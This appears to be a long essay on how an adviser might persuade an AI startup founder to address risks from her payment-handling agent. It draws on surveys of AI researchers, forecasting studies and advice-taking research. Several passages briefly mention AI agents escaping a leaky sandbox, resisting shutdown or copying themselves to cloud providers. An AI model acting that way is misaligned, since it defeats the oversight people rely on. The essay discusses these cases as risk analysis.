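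In *What I Did this Summer* (2005), the investor Paul Graham wrote that he was surprised how frightened most of the first founders at his firm, Y Combinator, were of competitors. His rule was that competitors are rarely as dangerous as they seem, and that most will self-destruct. He was talking about losing customers, so the rule is less helpful to someone who fears that a rival will misuse a dangerous technology.

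### "We can't plan for that until we have a prototype"

The same essay by Graham supports a sixth belief, common at Topaz's company, that nobody can think usefully about safety before the thing exists. Graham had funded eight startups with at most $20,000 each, and he advised them to ignore "issues like scalability, internationalization, and heavy-duty security at first". When one group worried that it would have to rewrite its software from scratch, he told them it would be a bad sign if they didn't, because the main function of a first version is to be rewritten. He agreed that it's a pain to add features like security later, but he thought it worse never to need them because the first version was too big and rigid to evolve into something users wanted.

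Earlier that year, *How to Start a Startup* (Graham, 2005) argued that a startup's initial plans are almost certain to be wrong in some way, and that the only way to find out where is to try implementing them.

This is good advice for many companies, but a hurried founder may remember it as broader than it is. In a footnote, Graham defines heavy-duty security as "efforts to protect against truly determined attackers", so his advice doesn't excuse anyone from ordinary precautions. He also declined to claim that rapid prototyping was the right way to write every program. His reason applies only while the software is still mainly a way to try out its design. That was true of the founder's pilot, but her next release will spend customers' money without asking them.

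In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Coral agrees that the plan will be wrong. She tells Amber that all startups' business plans are, but that startups need them anyway. Writing a plan helps founders record what they believe, decide which beliefs to test first, and identify which results should alarm them. Graham's view is fairly similar. He worried a great deal when his own investors asked for a business plan, but he came to think that founders need only a couple of hours to write one, and that doing so will probably give them more ideas.

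Programmers have a rule against adding a feature before they need it, known as YAGNI, for "You Ain't Gonna Need It". Some of them also collect exceptions to the rule. Kaplan-Moss, in *Probably Are Gonna Need It*, applies the idea to application security and quotes the programmer Simon Willison's test of whether adding something later would be dramatically more expensive than adding it early. A founder who distrusts safety advice may find this test easier to accept because it comes from people who also dislike unnecessary work. Keeping each restaurant's card details separate is a plausible exception, since it's easier to do before six hundred customers' cards are in one store.

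### What researchers said when somebody asked

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers, nearly all chosen from people who had submitted papers to two large machine-learning conferences. Gates presented two arguments to them. One was that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The other was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off.

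The researchers were split on both arguments. Some who rejected them thought that ordinary development would solve the problem, or that testers would catch it before release. Some said that humans have conflicting aims too, or that perfect alignment wasn't necessary. On shutdown, they usually replied that designers would choose an objective that didn't create the incentive, or that people or other AI systems would be watching. Seventeen said they were more worried about misuse, and eleven thought humanity faced larger risks. Many assumed that someone else, such as the government or the leading companies, was dealing with it.

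Three-quarters of the researchers thought at some point in the conversation that AI of roughly human breadth would arrive eventually. Of those, 32 per cent expected it within fifty years and 40 per cent in fifty to two hundred years. Some people gave more than one answer. Another 22 per cent thought it would never arrive, most often because they couldn't see how current progress would lead there. Thirty people said at some stage that such AI wouldn't happen, but nine of them ended up estimating when it might.

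When Gates followed up five or six months later, 51 per cent reported that the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 per cent said it had led them to do something new at work. Those would be very good results for one conversation, but they are self-reported, there was no comparison group, and a lasting effect could include irritation as well as worry.

The interviews are also dated. They took place months before the release of ChatGPT, when some of the researchers didn't know how far AI had progressed. Some who weren't interested in alignment research said they'd need to see the problem in a current system before they would work on it. An adviser can now point to the Hugging Face incident as a real case. It doesn't settle the argument, because LeCun and Jordan both accept that it happened but attribute it to bad engineering. Still, the adviser is now more likely to have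 to argue about why an AI system did such a thing than to have to show that one could, as he would have in 2022.

Field drew up a list of common objections from the transcripts of 42 of these interviews, with the help of a language model. Field then emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published machine-learning papers, and 111 took part. About two-thirds were academics and a sixth worked in industry. Only about ten were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that Field was on. Because only 10 per cent responded, the results are a poor guide to what AI researchers as a whole believe, but they are more useful for seeing which beliefs go together.

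| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

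These percentages imply that at least a fifth of respondents thought both that the risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. The two views are compatible, so a builder who says the danger is exaggerated may still be willing to do something about it, and an adviser who assumes she is an opponent will miss this.

Field describes two world views, AI as a controllable tool and AI as an uncontrollable agent. The pattern is there, but the correlations are weak. The correlation between thinking AGI too far away to worry about and thinking future AIs will be tools was 0.22. Squaring this shows that either answer accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in the other. Even the correlation between thinking AGI too far away and thinking the risks overstated was only 0.33, or about 11 per cent. So an adviser who hears one of these objections can't safely assume that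 the person holds the others.

### Does the builder just need to read more?

Field suggests that much of the sceptics' doubt may come from unfamiliarity with the arguments. In the survey, only 21 per cent of respondents said they knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. This is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. (According to the survey's abstract, only 21 per cent had heard of it, which doesn't match the detailed results.) People who knew more about it were less likely to think that we can always turn AI off, with a correlation of −0.30. Among those familiar with scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI systems as they grow more capable than people, 15 per cent agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41 per cent of the others.

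However, worried people have more reason to read about the subject, so the concern may have come before the knowledge. The handful of safety researchers will also have raised the correlations, since they know the terms and are worried. Familiarity with instrumental convergence was almost uncorrelated (0.09) with agreeing that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, which uses a separate 2022 survey, also reports that researchers who had thought more about human-level AI were more concerned about it, but it doesn't establish the cause either.

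Field's survey included a small experiment that avoids this problem. Each participant read one of four short passages, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was an ordinary news story about AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. People became slightly more concerned afterwards, but the shifts weren't statistically significant. Only 87 people reached this part of the survey, about 22 per passage, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, an adviser shouldn't expect much from sending the founder an article.

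The Forecasting Research Institute gave people far more time. It had already run a tournament in which specialists and good general forecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that neither side materially changed the other's views. In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI. Eleven were concerned experts, and the eleven sceptics were two experts and nine "superforecasters", people with excellent prediction records. For eight weeks they read, argued and looked for cruxes, which are beliefs that would change someone's conclusion if they changed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is the peer-reviewed account.

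At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 0.10 per cent, and the median concerned participant put it at 25 per cent. By the end, the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent. Some of even this small convergence was due to outside events. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention after the release of GPT-4. Ignorance of the other side's arguments is a poor explanation for the remaining gap, because each group could summarise them well.

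One of the best cruxes was whether the testing group now called METR would find before 2030 that an AI system could act autonomously in certain ways, such as resisting attempts to shut it down. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between the two sides by only around 5 per cent, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The crux was also open to interpretation. A reader asked whether an AI would meet the shutdown condition by copying itself to several cloud providers, or would have to infiltrate secure private computing clusters, which the reader thought much harder.

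Most of the disagreement was about things nobody can check by 2030, such as how long it will take AI to far surpass humans, how often it will develop lethal goals and how well society will respond. These disagreements rested on different starting points. Sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones.

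The two groups' practical views were sometimes closer than their probability estimates. The sceptics gave a median estimate of 30 per cent, and the concerned group 40 per cent, for serious harm of any kind from AI over the next thousand years, including large falls in population or wellbeing. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of losing 60 per cent of humanity was 1 per cent or 25 per cent. An adviser who argued with such people only about the probability could miss that they already agreed with him about what to do.

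Gates asked researchers whether anything had changed, while the institute measured how far a probability moved. This may help explain why half of Gates's researchers reported a lasting effect after one interview, while the institute's participants hardly changed their estimates in two months. The institute had also picked people who already disagreed strongly, whereas Gates spoke to some who had never thought about the subject, and they seemed more willing to revise their guesses. It's reasonable to hope that a builder who has never considered a failure will change their mind more than one who has considered it and has a settled view. The founder disagrees with the adviser mostly about what her agent can do with a payment card, which they could check in an afternoon.

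### When the builder is right

Sometimes the builder dismisses a danger because she understands the system and the adviser doesn't. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that an atomic bomb might be hot enough to ignite the nitrogen in the atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in the calculation and concluded that the air was extremely unlikely to burn. Teller was right to raise the question, but repeating it unchanged after Bethe had answered it would have been foolish.

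Advisers on AI also have gaps in their knowledge. In Field's survey, the most concerned people were slightly less familiar with practical machine learning than the others. If not knowing safety research counts against a sceptic's opinion, the same standard should apply to a worried person who doesn't know how engineers build these systems.

It is easy to make this mistake with the Hugging Face incident. Jordan told Cerf that OpenAI had let its agents do whatever they wanted and even encouraged them, and that alarmists then presented the result as self-aware machines looking for a way to destroy humanity. He said nobody in chemical engineering would have allowed explosions just to see how bad things could get. An adviser who tells the founder that the agents "wanted to escape" will lose credibility with her if she has read about the leaky sandbox. He'd do better to agree with LeCun about the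 sandbox and ask what her company has in place of one. If a company with OpenAI's resources can build a bad sandbox, she has some reason to check her own safeguards again.

The adviser may also be wrong about her product. He assumes that every copy of the agent can reach all the stored cards, but perhaps the agent never sees a card. It may send each order to a separate payment service that knows which restaurant the order came from, charges that restaurant's card and refuses anything over £5,000. In that case the founder is right to call his story silly, because the agent can't use another restaurant's card, and the adviser should say so and drop the story. He would still have reason to worry about the credit agreement, since an agent doesn't need a card to accept a supplier's terms.

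### Questions for Thursday

The adviser can find out most of this by asking, as long as he sincerely wants to know. Each of these questions is likely to bring out one of the six beliefs.

| What she may believe | A question to ask | What to discuss if she does |
|---|---|---|
| The capability is far off | What would the agent have to be able to do before this worried you? | Whether it can already do that in a test |
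| It follows instructions | If it tried another restaurant's card, what would stop it? | Whether anything besides the instruction would stop it |
| We can fix problems as they appear | How would you find out, and how much money would be gone by then? | How to notice sooner and lose less |
| Misuse matters more | Who do you think is most likely to cause trouble? | Limits that work against both a crook and a mistake |
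| A competitor will do it anyway | What would you do differently if nobody else were launching in November? | What a delay would cost, and what she can do without one |
| We can't plan until it's running | What will the release teach you that the pilot couldn't? | Whether she could learn it with fewer customers or less money |

He won't have time to ask six questions and discuss the answers in half an hour. The one about the other restaurant's card is probably the best to begin with, because it's about her system, she can answer it in a sentence, and her answer may show that he has misunderstood. If there's time, he should also ask what would change her mind. He ought to know what would change his own, since it's hardly fair to ask her if nothing she could show him would make him stop worrying.

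Suppose she answers, "It wouldn't try. We've told it to use only the customer's own card." Then she is relying on the instruction, and the conversation should be about what happens if the agent doesn't follow it as she expects. Can the agent read the other cards? Has anyone tested what it does when a card is declined, using a copy of the system with fake accounts? Discussion of the competitor can wait, because she doesn't yet think there's a problem worth delaying for.

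Or suppose she says, "Nothing, probably. But if I'm not out by November, they'll have signed half my customers." She has accepted the failure he came to warn her about. Retelling the story with a more frightening ending would use up the half hour and perhaps convince her that he wasn't listening. He should ask which customers she expects to lose and how she knows, whether they have contracts, and what they'd say if she launched on time but still required their approval on every order for another month. He may learn that the competitor is less of a threat than she fears, or that November does matter and he'll have to look for something she can do by then.

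## Choosing who raises the concern

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Amber expects Topaz to dismiss Coral as "just an operating-systems guy" who has never watched a drone crash. She later reports a more considered objection from him. Topaz respects computer security as its own field, but he doesn't believe that securing an operating system is the same problem as building merchant drones.

He could be doubting whether Coral knows enough about drones or whether she is one of his own people. A month with his engineers would help her learn about drones, but she would still be from another trade. An adviser can study the founder's payment system before Thursday but can't join her company, so it helps to know whether a listener cares more about knowledge or about being an insider.

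### The same criticism from an insider

People take criticism of their group better from a member than from an outsider, even if the words are the same. Psychologists call this the intergroup sensitivity effect. In *Criticizing Groups from the Inside and the Outside*, Hornsey and Imani (2004) tested whether it occurs because listeners think outsiders know too little about the group. Australbeans who criticised Australia met with less defensiveness than foreigners who did, and the foreigners' experience of the country made no difference. Reactions depended on whether listeners thought the critic meant to be constructive.

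People take criticism better from insiders than from outsiders, and Matthew Hornsey attributed this to suspicion about motive. He told the University of Queensland (2004) that people assume an insider has the group's interests at heart, and that it is naive to think anyone judges criticism on its content alone. He had found the same pattern among Queenslanders, Muslims and university students.

Many of the early experiments were too small to be reliable and recorded only what people said about the critic. Thürmer and McCrea (2021), in *Disentangling the intergroup sensitivity effect*, ran a larger experiment with a plan registered in advance, also measured what people did, and found the effect again. They had expected only committed members of the criticised group to act on their annoyance, but the effect was even larger among bystanders who belonged to neither group. This suggests that people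 are enforcing a general rule against criticising other people's groups. *The intergroup sensitivity effect among racial groups in the United States* (2023) also found the effect among African American, European American and Latinx students.

The bystander result is a reason for an outside adviser to meet the founder alone. If her investor or a colleague is in the room, the adviser can't count on them to judge neutrally.

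These experiments tested criticism of a whole group, though, and none of them involved engineers. "Your agent can read the wrong card" is a criticism of an agent. It becomes a criticism of a group if the adviser needlessly adds that startups never think about security. It's also unclear whether a founder would count only her staff as insiders, or anyone who has ever shipped a product in a hurry.

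The finding about motive is probably the most useful one for an adviser. If it applies to builders, Coral would gain more from convincing Topaz that she wants his drones to succeed than from learning about drones. But she doesn't want them to succeed. She tells Amber that the world would be better if the company didn't exist, and Topaz would be right if he suspected this. An adviser who privately hopes a project will fail should probably let someone else raise the concern.

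### How far advice moves people

Researchers have a simple way to measure how much notice people take of advice. A participant estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate, and may then revise her own. The weight of advice is the distance she moves towards the adviser's figure, divided by the distance she could have moved:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

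Suppose the founder thinks a typical breach by her agent would cost £50,000, and the adviser says £300,000. If she revises her estimate to £150,000, she has moved £100,000 out of a possible £250,000, so the weight she gave his advice is 0.4. The weight would be 0 if she had ignored him and 1 if she had adopted his figure.

That 0.4 would be an ordinary result. In *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) combined 129 datasets from 17,296 people and found an average of 0.39. They warn that the true figure may be lower because studies with weak results seem to have gone unpublished. The benchmark is 0.5 because two equally well-informed people who make independent errors usually do better by averaging their guesses. A founder who knows her agent much better than the adviser does has good reason to move less than halfway toward the adviser's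 estimate.

Of the factors that Bailey and colleagues could test together, only the description of the adviser clearly made a difference. Advice received a weight of 0.48 when the description suggested it would be good, 0.37 when the description was neutral and 0.32 when it suggested the advice would be poor. In the founder's case, the same £300,000 figure would move her to £170,000 if it came from someone she took for an expert, and to £130,000 if it came from an apparent novice. The expert has a worthwhile advantage, but the novice would still move her two-thirds as far.

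This seems to contradict Hornsey and Imani, who found that experience didn't help an outsider at all, but the two kinds of experiment measure different things. Typical questions in advice experiments are about the rent of a flat or the number of coins in a jar, and nobody's pride depends on the answers, whereas people do identify with their country. So it seems reasonable to choose the speaker based on the message. An outside expert is a good person to tell the founder what a breach would cost. If the message is that her company has become careless, she'd probably take it better from someone who works there.

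Averages also hide how individuals respond to advice. Helmer, Ventura and colleagues analysed more than 100,000 observations from 49 experiments in *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, comparing how often people declined advice, adopted it or compromised. Overall, people compromised most often and fairly rarely adopted the advice in full, but in some experiments they declined it more often than they compromised. An adviser who brings the founder a recommendation should expect her to accept part of it or none.

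There are two other reasons not to take 0.39 as a forecast for Thursday. First, 111 of the 129 samples received their advice through a computer, and only two met an adviser face to face. Second, when someone moves their estimate away from the advice, researchers usually record a zero. If the adviser irritated the founder so much that she cut her estimate to £20,000, researchers in most of these studies would record the same result as if she had ignored him.

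### Builders who feel powerful

Founders have more power than most people who receive advice. In *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011), 254 adults guessed the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time they had power over others, some about a time they lacked it, and the rest about their recent meals. Afterwards, everyone saw another person's estimates, which were in fact the right answers to the nearest dollar.

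The people who had written about having power gave this advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.26 for those who had described their meals and 0.28 for those who had written about lacking power. The first group was also more confident in its initial guesses, although these were no more accurate than the other groups'. In a second experiment, 126 students guessed university tuition fees, and the powerful group gave advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.25 for the powerless group. The powerful group's final guesses were off by about $10,000 on average, compared with $8,700 for the powerless group, though that difference could be due to chance.

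On the founder's £250,000 gap, a weight of 0.19 instead of 0.26 would leave her at £97,500 instead of £115,000. This modest difference comes from a few minutes of writing about power. Having real power for years might do more, but See and colleagues' survey of working life doesn't suggest a large effect. They asked 208 people about to start a business degree how much power they had at work, and asked their co-workers how readily each person took advice. The raw correlation was only −0.09. It reached −0.12 and became statistically significant after adjustment for several factors, including whether co-workers thought the person a good leader. People rated as good leaders took noticeably more advice than others.

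Tost, Gino and Larrick (2012), in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking*, reported a much stronger effect. In one experiment, students who had written about having power ignored experienced advisers on 75.5 per cent of judgements, compared with 9.4 per cent for students who had written about lacking it. If that were right, sending a famous expert to a powerful founder would be close to useless. But Harvard revoked Francesca Gino's tenure in 2025 over research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors, a project that collects information from her colleagues on who supplied the data for papers she co-wrote, lists all four experiments in this one as hers. The project doesn't vet the answers it receives, and the listing doesn't prove that anything is wrong with the experiments. Still, it would be unwise to choose a speaker based on them until independent researchers have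 repeated them.

In See and colleagues' experiments, power seemed to make people take less advice mainly by making them more confident. A founder's confidence is partly justified, because she built the agent and the adviser didn't. She has less reason to be confident about things outside her experience, such as how thieves test stolen cards, so an outsider with the right background can tell her something she doesn't know. A stranger can also have an influence, since about half of the researchers Gates interviewed reported a lasting effect.

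### People who do this for a living

Computer security specialists have long had to ask busy people to do tiresome things. For *"It's Scary…It's Confusing…It's Dull"* (2018), Julie Haney and Wayne Lutters interviewed 28 security advocates, whose job was to get others to adopt good practices. They worked in industry, universities, government and non-profit organisations. The advocates said that they had to earn their audience's trust first. They tried to be honest about the risks while leaving people feeling able to do something about them. They also looked for common ground with non-experts and gave them practical recommendations.

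This fits what Hornsey found about motive. But the advocates are explaining their own success. The people they advised might explain it differently, and some may have complied because their boss was watching.

Many software companies also appoint "security champions", developers with some extra training and responsibility for security who stay in their teams and keep writing code. Unlike Coral, a champion knows the system, and his teammates regard him as one of them. He can mention a problem over lunch while the design is still easy to change, whereas an outside reviewer may not see the design until a week before release.

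It's difficult to tell how much champions achieve, because a company that appoints them probably cares about security already. In *Finding Security Champions in Blends of Organisational Culture* (2017), Becker, Parkin and Sasse objected that organisations tend to use champions as local representatives of official policy, when somebody also needs to tell the security department which rules get in the way of people's work. A champion who only passes on orders may soon look like an outsider to his own team.

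### Coral's case for a cofounder

Coral would think a champion far too weak for Topaz's company. Amber suggests that the investors could press Topaz to appoint a Special Advisor on Robustness, who would report to the chief technology officer. She thinks he might agree, since he has told them that he is very concerned about drone safety and has had many long conversations about it over lunch. (Elsewhere Amber describes lunches at the company, where people complain about regulation.)

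Coral expects an adviser brought in by investors to fail. The adviser would have little political capital and would have to win an argument every time she wanted some convenient but risky service switched off by default. The person in charge would try to bargain with her as if she had invented the danger. Coral compares the job to building a house when you can only touch the bricks with tweezers. Coral would want three experienced professionals working full-time with high authority on a new kind of secure operating system, one of them a cofounder. On a project like the drones, she thinks the person with security mindset needs at least a cofounder's status and the personal trust of any cofounders who lack the skill.

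Suppose the drones' safety depends on ten decisions, and the adviser wins four out of five arguments. Her chance of winning all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent. To have an even chance, she'd need to win each one 93 per cent of the time, and her colleagues would be losing patience by the tenth. A cofounder who can make the decisions doesn't have to win each argument.

Coral's evidence is weaker than her argument. She points to websites that require capital letters, digits and punctuation, and so accept "Password1!" but reject a much stronger string of random words. She says every such site shows that nobody around the chief executive had both the knowledge and the status to say that the login system was embarrassing. But official American guidance recommended such rules for years, so some of those sites were probably following expert advice.

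The story of the medical-equipment maker, which gave the job to a manager it already trusted, is better support, although it's only an anecdote.

Coral also overlooks that a cofounder owns a large part of the company and wants to reach the market as much as anyone. She may have the authority to delay a release but gradually become less willing to use it, and there may be nobody above her who would notice. An outsider with no shares is easier to ignore but has less reason to fool herself about the risks.

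Her demand applies to projects that have to invent their own safety practices. She allows that a careful programmer building a simple system connected to the Internet might look up the usual defences, rely on software that professionals have already checked, and "not do too horribly". The founder's product has both kinds of problem. Keeping one restaurant's card away from another restaurant's order is an old problem with well-tested solutions, and a respected friend could point the founder to one in half an hour. But nobody has standard practices for an agent that runs for weeks and looks for its own way round a declined card. For that, the founder may need somebody who is there every day and can hold up a release, and the adviser could tell her so on Thursday.

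### Five possible speakers

Few projects have a suitable cofounder, so an adviser usually has to choose among people with some of what Coral wants.

| Speaker | Access to the system | Independence from the builder | What the speaker can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer on the team | Sees the code and the daily decisions | Low, since the builder controls pay and promotion | Job and friendships |
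| An internal safety lead | Wide if the builder allows it | Partial, since the builder sets the budget | Position, staff and influence |
| An investor | Accounts, board papers and what the builder chooses to show | Doesn't need a salary but wants growth | Money, and the builder's goodwill |
| An outside expert | Little without an invitation | High unless the builder is a client | Reputation, and the next invitation |
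| An embedded evaluator | Potentially close to an employee's | Depends on who pays and who can end the arrangement | Access, and perhaps future contracts |

The people who know most about a system tend to be the ones its builder can most easily punish. An engineer on the team may have noticed the shared card store months ago and decided that raising it wasn't worth an argument. An internal safety lead has a formal duty to speak up, but the role depends on the company's continued interest. OpenAI, for example, dissolved its team on superhuman AI.

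An investor can get a meeting whenever he likes, but a founder who hopes to raise more money may only be polite to him. Coral warns that a leader who has impressed investors with talk of security will see a real expert as a political threat, because the expert might spoil that impression. If an investor recommends the expert, the founder may therefore be busy protecting his own reputation with that investor. An expert the founder had asked for would do better.

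An embedded evaluator works for an outside organisation but is based inside the company, with access to its systems and staff. The role is meant to combine an employee's knowledge with an outsider's freedom. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for such evaluators in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to having them whether or not other companies did. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment.

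By early October these pledges were less than four weeks old, too recent to show how they would work. Much will depend on whether the companies can choose and dismiss their evaluators, and on whom the evaluators may tell if they find something alarming. An evaluator who can see everything but needs the company's permission to discuss it outside is about as independent as an employee. And unless the company agrees to wait for her approval, she still has to persuade it each time, which was Coral's objection to the Special Advisor.

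### When to send someone else

An adviser should consider letting someone else raise the concern if the builder has good reason to doubt his motives. The adviser might, for example, sell security audits, work with a competitor or have said publicly that the whole industry should stop. If he raises the concern himself, he should disclose any such interest, but someone without one can go straight to the risk. An adviser who has already quarrelled with the builder over something else should also consider letting another person speak.

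The person raising the concern may be unable to answer ordinary questions about the system. If the founder asks why the risk would remain when a payment service checks every order, and he doesn't know what such a service checks, he needs a colleague who does. Sometimes they should go together, since the founder trusts him and his colleague knows about payments.

Employees have another reason to let someone else raise the concern. An engineer who depends on the founder for a work visa takes a much bigger risk by raising it than a friend who might no longer have lunch with the founder. If the friend can make the same point from public information, he should. If he can't, he must not repeat what the engineer told him in a way that identifies the engineer, and at a small company almost any detail could.

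A substitute may not really believe in the danger and may drop the argument at the first objection. Coral doubts that Amber has enough security mindset to identify an executive who has sufficiently more of it, and an adviser who isn't a security specialist has the same trouble choosing a spokesperson. He can at least ask the candidate to explain the failure in her own words and then put the founder's likely objections to her. Coaching her secretly is also a bad idea, because a founder who finds out will wonder what the two of them wanted, and suspicion about motive made people defensive in Hornsey's experiments.

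In the invented case, the adviser has little reason to step aside. The founder knows him, respects him as an engineer and has offered him the time. He doesn't know how her agent gets at the cards, but the developer who wrote that part of the system does. The adviser could ask the founder to bring the developer for the first ten minutes, and send them both his question in advance so that the developer doesn't have to admit a mistake in front of his boss without warning. If the developer says that the agent can't see another restaurant's card and can show why, the adviser should drop that worry. If the developer says that it can, the founder will hear it from one of her own people.

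## Opening the conversation without talking down

The adviser has his question about the payment cards, and the developer who can answer it may be at Thursday's meeting. The adviser can still spoil the meeting in the first minute if the founder thinks he has come to explain her own job to her. Amber feared this when she asked Coral not to begin by telling Topaz how to think.

### Why correct advice can insult

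Condescending to someone means treating them as less competent than they are, so whether a remark is condescending depends on who hears it. "Remember that a web page can contain instructions aimed at the agent" would help a restaurant owner trying out the product, but it would annoy an engineer who has just spent three months filtering such pages.

Safety advice can sound condescending because a warning suggests that the listener hasn't thought of the danger. If the founder has already thought of it, the adviser has underestimated her. If she hasn't, he judged her correctly and hasn't condescended to her, in the sense of underestimating her. But he has still pointed out an oversight, possibly in front of someone who works for her, and she may feel talked down to anyway.

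General advice is also mostly redundant for a competent listener. Suppose a checklist for agents that handle money has ten items, all correct, and the founder has already dealt with nine of them. If an adviser goes through the whole list, she may stop listening before he reaches the one she doesn't know.

Advice about security mindset is the hardest to give. An adviser who offers to help a founder question her assumptions is claiming to reason better than she does about a product she built. He might be right, as Coral might be about Topaz, but he can't prove it in half an hour, and she is unlikely to welcome the attempt.

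### Distance, power and the size of the request

Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, in their 1987 book *Politeness*, offered a rough way to think about how much a remark threatens the person who hears it. They started from two things that nearly everyone wants: other people's approval, and freedom to act without interference. Criticism threatens the first and a request threatens the second. A safety warning usually contains both. They treated the total threat as a sum:

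weight of the threat = social distance + hearer's power over the speaker + size of the imposition

Suppose an adviser warns a founder that the agent may be able to read every restaurant's card. He could then ask to spend an afternoon testing it with fake accounts, or ask her to give up her November launch. We can compare the two requests by adding invented scores, from 1 to 5, for distance, power and imposition. He's a friend, so the distance is 1. She can end the meeting but isn't his boss, so her power is 2. The test is an imposition of 1 and the delay is a 5, so the totals are 4 and 8. A stranger, at a distance of 4, would score 7 if he asked for the test. On these numbers, the founder would find a small request from a stranger slightly easier to hear than a big one from a friend.

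The adviser can control only how much he asks of her. He can't get to know her much better by Thursday or change who runs the company.

Brown and Levinson expected speakers to become more indirect as the total of social distance, the listener's power and the size of the imposition rose, until they only hinted or said nothing. This seems true to life, and it's worrying because people would then make their most important requests vaguely, and in an emergency the listener could miss the warning.

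The terms have no units, so nobody should take the arithmetic seriously. The theory also treats politeness as a remedy, although politeness can be condescending. For example, if the adviser warmly congratulates the founder on having thought about passwords, he is being polite but also implying that he expected less of her.

### The argument over "amateur"

Kokotajlo's *Preparing for “The Talk” with AI projects* proposed training insiders to argue for caution, and imagined a builder reassuring colleagues with the words "Fear not, I did [insert amateur safety strategy]." In the comments, one reader objected that it was condescending to assume you know more about an AI system than the person creating it. The reader wrote that the system's creator might count as a professional, and that an outsider who knew nothing about the project was more likely to be the amateur.

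Kokotajlo replied that he hadn't assumed this. He said that making AI capable and making it safe were related but distinct fields, and that someone great at one might not be so great at the other. A builder who tried to make an AI safe without knowing the safety literature was probably an amateur. By this standard, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the best-known AI textbook and has worked on safety for years, was a safety professional, but most AI scientists weren't. Kokotajlo added that he didn't claim to be a professional AI scientist himself.

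He was right that the skills differ. The British bank surely knew more about its cash machines than the man with the card encoder did, but he was the one who noticed that nothing tied a PIN to an account. This shows only that a builder's safety strategy may be amateurish, whereas Kokotajlo, in square brackets, called every strategy amateurish before anyone had described one. An insider who prepared for the conversation with that phrase in mind would expect to hear something foolish and might miss a good idea.

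The reply also became heated. Kokotajlo wrote that the accusation dismayed him because it was an obvious straw man, and wondered whether he had touched a nerve or used the wrong tone. The commenter could easily have taken this as a second insult, but answered "It did." The commenter had nearly said nothing, but decided to express the frustration because the post was about reaching people who disagree. "Well said," Kokotajlo answered. "I'm glad you spoke up."

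Two things probably helped them recover. Kokotajlo had allowed that his tone might be at fault, so the commenter could say yes without admitting to being oversensitive. They had also each given some ground on other points. Kokotajlo admitted that he'd been unclear about the month's delay and agreed with the commenter's warning about overconfidence. The commenter agreed that people are good at rationalising a conclusion they want, but didn't want anyone to rationalise the opposite one either, and Kokotajlo accepted that too. They never settled whether "amateur" was fair. (They were also writing, with time to calm down between replies, which the adviser won't have on Thursday.)

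Sceptics also condescend to worriers. The commenter's suggestion that the outsider was more likely to be the amateur is a mild example, and sympathy can be more irritating. Someone tells a friend he believes AI could kill a great many people, and the friend, who doesn't believe it, asks how he's coping. The friend means well but has started treating the fear as the problem, and it's hard to object to kindness without souring the conversation. If the founder says the adviser reads too much frightening stuff online, the adviser needn't defend his state of mind. He can cheerfully agree and ask whether the agent can read another restaurant's card, since the answer doesn't depend on how anxious he is.

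### A hundred conversations with academics

Marius Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, talked to between 100 and 200 academics about AI safety while he was a student in Tübingen. The count in his *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) includes everything from short chats to invited talks, and most of the academics were PhD students. He met some of them at two gatherings of machine-learning students, beside a poster headed "AI safety introduction—questions welcome" that took about an hour to make.

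Most people were more open to the subject than he had expected, but they strongly disliked alarm. They were less likely to take him seriously when he began with human extinction, and he thought they suspected him of wanting attention or of using an enormous imagined harm to make up for a tiny probability. He sympathised, because he is also sceptical when people tell him that nuclear power plants or fertiliser will end civilisation. He can't picture how it would happen.

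Listeners responded better to technical problems. He would start with how hard it is to understand what happens inside an AI system, or to keep control of one. Often he only needed to point out how quickly language models such as GPT-3 were improving and ask what could go wrong in ten years if nobody understood them.

Hobbhahn also stopped trying to convince people and instead explained why some people were worried. When he was trying to convert them, most conversations felt like failures, and he was less open to criticism because he assumed he was right. He compares being the target of such an attempt to a visit from Jehovah's Witnesses. Once he was only explaining, he found the conversations more collaborative, and he learned from academics about research on robustness and interpretability that he hadn't known.

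Hobbhahn found post-docs and professors the most dismissive. He suggests this was because their status depended on their existing work, they were talking to a student, and they had watched earlier excitement about AI come to nothing. At least the first reason also applies to a founder with a product to launch. Hobbhahn had only a handful of conversations with post-docs and professors, some of the professors were intrigued, and he warns against treating these conversations as strong evidence.

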